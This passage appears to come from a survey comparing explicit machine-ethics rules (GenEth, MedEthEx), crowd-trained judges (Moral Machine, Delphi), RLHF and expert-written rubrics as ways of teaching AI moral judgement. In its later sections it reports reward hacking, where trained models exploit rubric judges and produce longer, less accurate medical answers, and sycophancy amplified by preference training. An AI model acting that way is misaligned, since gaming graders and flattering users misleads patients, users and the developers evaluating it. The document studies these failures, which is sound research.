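But the Andersons' rule sets lower bounds instead of adding values together. The clause that protects a fully autonomous refusal has a lower bound on autonomy but none on benefit, so it gives the same answer whether the benefit is 4 or 10,000. If an ethicist entered the manager's case with the right verdict, the search would produce a similar clause, and the number of stockholders would no longer affect the answer.

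A harder problem for the rule is that benefits to many people sometimes do justify a small intrusion, as when a driver has to pull over for an ambulance. To get both this case and the prison case right, the program would need an autonomy scale fine enough to distinguish them, and an ethicist would have to supply cases of both kinds. This question could not have come up with the medical scales, because they included the number of people affected in a score that stopped at 2, so a severe harm to one person would have received the same score as a severe harm to 10,000.

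Hooker and Kim's own method does not save this labour, because people must still identify the reasons behind each action. They suggest that a first fully automatic version might run in an "ethical blocks world", a simplified setting where every agent has exactly defined plans.

### Leaving disputed cases alone

The Andersons also deliberately excluded decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expected this to rule out fewer cases than it might seem to, because people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. They also thought GenEth could show whether two ethicists disagreed because they saw different features in a case, saw the same features to different degrees, or weighed them differently.

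Hooker and Kim reply that the Andersons had often hoped machine ethics would make progress on dilemmas that ethicists could not resolve, and that it can hardly do so if machines avoid those dilemmas.

Their other reply, that "not making a choice is itself a choice", is most convincing once a machine is running. A car whose brakes have failed will hit someone whether or not its designers have settled the ethics. Before a machine is in use, people can still decide not to build it, or to leave certain decisions to a doctor. The Andersons seem to have had this earlier decision in mind, since they thought people were unlikely to let a machine decide what to do when a patient refuses treatment. Keeping a machine out can also do harm, for example when a patient gets no reminder, but at least a person makes that choice and can be asked to defend it.

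Reward models cannot abstain in this way, because they score every answer. If a chatbot declines to take sides on a disputed question, the reward model still scores that reply, and the people who supplied the comparisons may not have liked such replies. Visitors to LMArena, for example, tended to vote against refusals.

### What comparisons removed

Labellers can compare two answers without describing them, so the same person can compare two replies about antibiotics and then two poems. The reward model takes the text directly as input and can also score answers that nobody has compared.

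RLHF can score answers about situations that its designers never considered. Since few of InstructGPT's comparisons concerned moral questions, its score for an answer about refusing chemotherapy would depend largely on comparisons about other subjects. That score may be unreliable, but RLHF will always produce one, whereas a GenEth principle for driving is useless for chemotherapy.

### Eighteen million choices about a car

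Some researchers who wanted crowds to teach machines moral judgement directly used a fixed list of features at first. In each session on the Moral Machine website, visitors saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups the car should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017, for AAAI 2018), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people to build a system that could choose for the car.

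The system describes each outcome by 23 features. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many characters there are in total, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog. The website generated each dilemma from these features, so nobody had to score the dilemmas by hand, but a real car would have to recognise the features on the road.

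For each visitor, the researchers fitted a weight for every feature, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry with a slightly different curve. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people. In an emergency, the car would add up the average weights for each outcome and choose the one with the highest total. The researchers proved that, for this kind of model, that outcome would be a winner under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never hurts an option for moving up in people's rankings, so they did not have to choose among the many ways of counting votes.

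The averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But those votes were simulated, so the figures measure how little the averaging loses, not how well the fitted models match real people's choices. Each visitor made about 14 choices on average, too few to determine 23 weights. When Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on artificial voters with only ten features, it picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100.

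The weights also have the weakness seen in the medical cases. Because they are added, crossing illegally lowers a group's score by the same amount whether it has one member or five. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that visitors may be hasty or poorly informed, that gender and profession are questionable grounds for deciding who lives, and that the features leave out the probability and degree of harm.

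Some of the same researchers worked on a smaller system that avoids several of these problems. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decides which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared options, many answering up to 100 questions, and models fitted to their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the subject and were affected by the results, which seems a better basis for a decision than 14 answers from a casual website visitor.

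*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the Moral Machine data. It treats 137 countries as voters, fits 24 weights to each, and simulates which outcome each would choose in 10,000 pairs of randomly generated outcomes. The respondents come from much of the world, but they can express preferences only about the features on the list.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a neural network trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations described in ordinary English. Nobody gave it a list of features to look for, and a user could type in almost anything and get a short verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Like a reward model, it learned from crowd workers and produced no written rule, but its data were mostly labels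 on single situations rather than choices between two.

In the final version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that they combined four existing collections of judgements, mostly from educated white Americans, and used software to expand them. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a false statement by replacing "kind" with "rude", and trained Delphi to agree with the original and disagree with the altered version. The number of separate human judgements is therefore well below 1.7 million.

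Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to Rawls's 1951 paper, which the MedEthEx team also cited. Jiang's team reads it as a proposal to collect many people's verdicts and look for patterns, whereas Rawls was strict about who could judge. But they also cite his later view that principles should correct common opinion, and they accept that a model trained only on crowd verdicts will pick up the crowd's prejudices.

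Crowd workers checked 1,000 of Delphi's answers to new situations and accepted 92.8%. Without examples to learn from, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of its examples, so much of its ability must have come from the underlying language model. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi was 80.4% accurate at sorting actions into good, bad and a matter of choice, and 94.5% accurate when good and a matter of choice counted as one class.

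The public tried Delphi on less ordinary questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it acceptable to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion, and that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. The site added a disclaimer within days, and later a form with three boxes to tick. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also struggled with the law, for example on whether being in a hurry excuses running a red light. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, so even a 1% failure rate would mean more than 40,000 bad answers.

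Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of about 8,100 statements, and in 6% of those about social and economic status. When the statements said people *should* have the right, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore accurately describe a world that does not respect the right, which is a risk of teaching a machine from descriptions of what people think. Other errors came from the researchers' choice of whom to ask. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

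*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, questions whether the training data are a fair sample of moral situations. Delphi's answers included medical advice (it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy) and a religious rule (Mormons shouldn't drink coffee). The Andersons had avoided this confusion by having an ethicist name the morally relevant features, but Delphi's designers gave up that control so that it could handle more situations.

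### How training enlarges a small preference

RLHF's wide reach has a similar drawback, because a reward model also learns preferences that nobody meant to teach. The most familiar is a preference for flattery. Gaebler and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that people are more likely to choose answers that match their own views, and that training on those choices can lead to answers that agree with the user at the expense of truth.

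A slight human preference for agreement can make a language model agree with the user nearly always. Suppose 60% of people choose the answer that agrees with the user when two answers are otherwise equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement is then worth about 0.41 points of reward. With InstructGPT's penalty strength of 0.02, the language model that best balances reward and penalty would multiply the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.41/0.02), which is more than 600 million. Training may stop well short of that, but the reward keeps pushing in the same direction.

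Flattery is hard to detect in a single answer, since a chatbot may agree with a user who is right. Gaebler and colleagues therefore remove the user's opinion from the request, collect new answers and check whether the substance changes. The reward they fitted to AI rankings favoured flattery, even though the AI judges were following Claude's constitution, so replacing the crowd with an AI grader did not remove the problem. Because their reward consists of separate criteria, they could see this incentive and penalise it. They also trained ordinary reward models on labels with a gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it.

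Length and layout can distort a learned reward in the same way. If labellers prefer longer answers because they are usually more thorough, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Movva and colleagues found that layout helped answers win on LMArena even when length was held constant. Some of that advantage may be deserved because layout can make an answer clearer, but a score alone doesn't separate clarity from decoration.

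Moral questions on which people disagree raise a related problem. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas and 51,776 commenters' judgements of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each dilemma so that language models would not recognise it, then asked ten models as many times as there were human judgements. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

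The models came close to the commenters' judgments when nearly everyone agreed. Across all the dilemmas, the gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of different models. Where commenters split almost evenly, it grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. Coin tosses would have matched the commenters better on these dilemmas, because the models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

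RLHF could produce this pattern, although the study did not test the cause. If 55% of people prefer one verdict, the reward gap is 0.2 points, but with a penalty of 0.02, the same calculation gives odds of about 23,000 to 1 in favor of that verdict for a model that started out undecided. The language model can therefore lose the disagreement in training even if the reward model represents it accurately.

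The models' reasons were narrower too. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. The people compared were commenters on one forum, who don't represent humanity, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Russo and colleagues improved the match between models and people by 64.3% by giving the models sets of values sampled from those that people mention on each topic, so at least part of the gap can be closed.

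### Language models that read the features

A language model can read a description and do some of the scoring, while a rule makes the decision. Jiang and colleagues built such a system around Delphi. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system first writes paraphrases and splits the event into parts, such as shooting a bear and saving your child. Delphi judges each piece. Another model infers likely causes and consequences, which the system checks against ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system then marks which judgements logically conflict and finds the set that fits together best.

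This version was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on the provocative questions that people had sent to the public site, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary situations. The rules therefore helped where the crowd's data were thin and slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. A reader can trace how the pieces lead to a verdict, but Delphi still supplies many of those pieces.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, come closer to the Andersons. Their design gives an AI system a separate moral module that uses explicit reasons to work out which types of action the system may take. The module learns from a "moral advisor", who could be a person or a committee of experts and who corrects it case by case. When an action is wrong, the advisor says so, explains why and names what the system should have done instead. Their example is an AI therapist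 that has to weigh a patient's privacy against the risk of self-harm.

The difficulty, as Jahn and colleagues explain, is that people have reasons to respect privacy but not to produce a particular string of words, so something must decide whether the therapist's next sentence respects privacy. Their paper illustrates the design with scenarios and leaves empirical evaluation to future work.

Other systems automate different steps:

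- *Principles2Plan* (2025) has a language model turn broad principles into specific rules for a planning program, which a person then reviews. It presents this as a way round the extensive manual work that earlier hybrid systems needed.
- *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses a language model to find features in moral scenarios, such as whether the victim consented, and then learns a readable weight for each. One of its tests had only 50 scenarios, all about stealing.
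- *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) is the nearest in technique to GenEth. A language model translates sentences into logical statements, and a rule learner works out new rules when the system answers a question wrongly. But the questions are about simple stories, such as where Sam went, and not about ethics.

The combination has shown clearer results in law, where the rules are already written down. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, cites a 2026 study in which language models reasoned better about statutes when a logic program worked out the answer.

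These systems remove much of the typing, but someone still has to choose the features and judge the cases a rule learns from, and a parser can't resolve disagreements among ethicists. Reading a case also requires moral judgement where errors matter most. In the MedEthEx rule, confusing some harm with severe harm never changes the answer, but misjudging the patient's autonomy changes it in 14 of the 18 cases. A language model might read the level of harm from a medical record quite reliably, but the record may not show whether a patient is refusing out of settled conviction or fear. MedEthEx left that judgement to a doctor, who could ask the patient.

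## Expert-written scoring criteria in current training

Since 2025, developers of language models have asked doctors, philosophers and other experts to write rubrics. Each rubric lists what a good answer to one request should contain and what it should avoid. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a mistake. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score, which developers use to test a finished model or as a reward in training.

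### Physicians' criteria

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians wrote 48,000 criteria for it. Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets it.

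People without medical training can use these criteria. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers checked Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, against 41,180 HealthBench criteria, about 30% of which describe content to avoid. Their coders were not clinicians, so they had GPT-4.1 do the marking.

Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on, for example about emergency referrals. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so a pair agreed about 78% of the time, close to the 77% for the outside ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test. But the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random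 at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement (kappa) is a little under 0.4.

The physicians' personal strictness explained little of their disagreement. Which physician did the marking accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Physicians disagreed about as often when medical knowledge was uncertain (13.4%) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). They disagreed more often (28.0%) when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information. They had only the text and could not ask for more. Missing information still explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician marked the same answer twice, so some of the rest may come from individual physicians marking inconsistently.

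GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for one physician's marking. This also means that a single mark on a borderline answer is weak evidence, whether it comes from the model or a physician.

### Moral philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, draws on ethicists' judgment as the Andersons did, but on a much larger scale. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. In one scenario, a person asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The criteria, weighted from -3 to +3, cover the considerations an answer should raise, the clarity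 of its reasoning, how it weighs considerations against each other, and whether its advice is helpful and harmless.

The *MoReBench* rubrics reward good reasoning towards either action, whereas the Andersons' ethicists had to say which action was better. To test this, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Disagreement among ethicists is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for the Andersons, who would have kept machines out of disputed cases. But a model can earn full marks for a well-argued choice that most ethicists would reject, provided the advice is not harmful.

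Two experts marked 7,176 answer-criterion pairs with a kappa of 0.75, about twice the physicians' figure. Their agreement was probably higher because each *MoReBench* criterion checks one specific point, such as whether the answer lists the people affected, whereas most of the general HealthBench criteria concern what an answer ought to do. Shafiei and colleagues found a similar gap between agreement on who benefits from an action and agreement on what to do. The 0.75 measures only how consistently experts apply existing criteria, and two philosophers might write quite different ones.

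The models that *MoReBench* tested in 2025 met about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that the comparison with philosophers was unfair, because the philosophers had written lists of considerations while the models had written essays. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, the results included 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

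Some of a model's low score therefore came from how an expert had phrased a criterion, which would matter a lot if the score were used as a training reward. The 84% to 89% is less impressive than it seems, because a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81%, although its own answers scored 54%. A long enough list will probably include most of what a philosopher would mention, but weighing the items is harder, as Zhu and Lazar accept.

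### From a test to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward. Few expert-written rubrics existed, so they had language models write them for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer to each. A rubric had seven or eight criteria on average, which the model labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two versions of the reward. In the first, a judge marked each criterion and a formula combined the marks by weight. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

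The single rating worked best. In relative terms, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on a hard multiple-choice science test than a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than using criteria written for each question.

A further experiment compared criteria by physicians with criteria by a language model, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training.

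| Source of the reward | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Criteria by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The experts' knowledge seems to have helped about as much when it came through a good answer as when it came through criteria they wrote themselves. However, GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and in the researchers' main tests, so part of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly.

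Rubrics can also work without experts. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model analyze failed attempts at problems in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, and list about 250 common errors for each field. Those problems have checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which combining checkable rewards for such problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

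### Turning a constitution into 329 criteria

Gaebler and colleagues wanted a reward covering a chatbot's general conduct, with weights that a developer could read and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Claude's constitution into sections and turn each instruction into criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and a quotation from the source. Over several rounds, they split criteria that mixed two behaviours. For example, they replaced "political balance" with one criterion for how fully an answer develops liberal arguments and another for conservative ones, because an answer that ignores both sides is as balanced as one that argues both. They ended up with 329 criteria, about 60% of them on being helpful or avoiding harm.

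Many of the criteria hardly ever applied to the experiments' questions. The researchers kept an active set of 89 whose scores varied enough to tell answers apart, along with the few they planned to adjust. An answer's reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + ... + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The model in training ranked the answers itself, and the researchers used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to find the weights that best predicted its rankings. In this extension, an answer's chance of ranking first is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the same rule then applies to the remaining answers.

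After changing a weight, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to each question from a fixed pool and trained the model to imitate those answers. They did this with three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

For political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. All three models moved towards conservative positions, including on subjects absent from training, such as abortion and guns. The reverse change moved them the other way. For helpfulness, the researchers raised the weights on four criteria, including one for treating the user as an intelligent adult. The models became more helpful but also more harmful, because the test used requests where the more helpful answer was the less safe one. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the balance between helpfulness and safety depended on the mixture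 of comparisons. With weighted criteria, a developer can set that balance with a number, but the two aims still conflict.

The flattery test compared the ratings given to the same poem or proof when the user asking for feedback liked it and when the user disliked it. Only the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings clearly rewarded flattery. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative, so the same constitution produced different incentives depending on which model applied it. A penalty on flattery greatly narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models but did not close it.

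The researchers then tested the effect of biased labels. A model read a description of a person and chose between two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The researchers reversed a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes, until every label favoured the stereotypical job. With ordinary reward models, the trained model's stereotypical recommendations rose substantially as the labels became more biased. With the rubric reward, they changed little, even though the researchers had refitted its weights to biased labels. The same difference appeared when the models recommended films.

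The rubric has a criterion for treating similar people differently, but none that records whether a man or a woman gains, so no weight can directly express a preference for the stereotype. The comparison probably makes the rubric look somewhat better than it is, because the ordinary reward models learned only from the job choices, while the rubric reward also had to fit unaltered rankings from the other three experiments. MedEthEx has a similar protection. If an ethicist accepted a man's refusal but challenged a woman's refusal with the same scores, no rule could fit both judgments. Bias could still enter if a doctor scored women's refusals as less autonomous.

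People can read this reward, but it was not learned from experts in ethics. A company wrote the constitution, a language model turned it into criteria, and the models in training supplied the rankings. Gaebler and colleagues say that their framework does not determine which priorities a model should have.

### Rubrics and the Andersons' principles

| Project | Who wrote the criteria | Number of criteria | How marks become a score |
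|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | About 48,000 | Weighted sum |
| *MoReBench* | Experts in moral philosophy | 23,018 | Weighted sum |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Language models, from reference answers | Seven or eight per question | Weighted sum, or one overall rating |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, from a constitution | 329, of which 89 active | Weighted sum with fitted weights |
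| Weir and colleagues | A language model, from failed attempts | About 250 per field | One matching error makes the answer wrong |

These rubrics cover far more situations than the Andersons' four domains, and anyone can read a criterion and object to it, but reading all the HealthBench criteria at ten seconds each would take more than 130 hours. The rubrics also don't state a general principle. A physician might write a rubric for the antibiotic patient that awards points for respecting his refusal, and one for the cancer patient that awards points for raising the matter again. Both rubrics would be right, but neither would state what distinguishes the two men. A model trained on many such rubrics may learn the distinction, but it would be stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read it, whereas MedEthEx had to find the distinction and state it explicitly.

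A rubric that applies to every question, like Gaebler and colleagues', has the opposite difficulty. If one criterion rewards respecting the patient's wishes and others reward preventing harm and securing a benefit, fixed weights on those graded scores cannot reproduce the ethicists' four verdicts. Someone has to write a separate criterion for the exception, such as "accepts a fully informed and free refusal, even when the patient may die", and give it enough points to outweigh the opposing criteria. The Andersons' program derived that exception from a single case.

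A language model also has to interpret each criterion, and two models often interpret the same principle differently. The philosophers' agreement on *MoReBench* suggests that specific points are easier to interpret than a vague standard, but splitting a standard this way gives a model in training more separate criteria to optimize for.

### How models exploit rubrics

A sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies the researchers' weights to two invented answers. One shows the formula and the patient's readings, then recommends all 780 units at once. The other recommends about 150 units and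 includes nothing else.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units in four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
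| Notes that the condition calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrecting | 0.9 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | 5.3 | 1.7 (32%) | 1.0 (19%) |

The dangerous answer gets the higher score. A large penalty for the full dose could fix this case, but the rubric's writer would have to foresee the mistake.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways training goes wrong, one of which is that the model learns to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts. During training on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as judge, they checked the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% by the end. Often the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. With a better judge, the share rejected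 stayed between 15% and 21%.

The other way can happen without any mistake by the judge. Even with the better judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for correctness or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead.

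Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. In ordinary training, nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check. Every 20 training steps, both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family score the answers to unfamiliar questions, and a widening gap between their scores is a warning. The check would miss faults that both judges share.

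The clearest evidence against the weighted sum comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' general criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text. A language model marked these answers too, but two other comparisons without a rubric also favoured the untrained model on medical questions.

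The incentive to mention items without analysis was visible before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The trained model's answers were worse, and shortening them by 42% did not restore the lost quality.

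Changing how the marks combine recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers sorted the criteria into groups without rewording them, and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method also specifies a failure for each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

Each group works much like a clause in the MedEthEx rule, where a surplus on one duty can't make up for a shortfall on another. But the groups' points are still added together, so a model can fail the group that matters most and still earn points from the others. With the full method, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' general criteria, well above the 26.0 from the weighted sum but below the 54.1 it had scored before any training.
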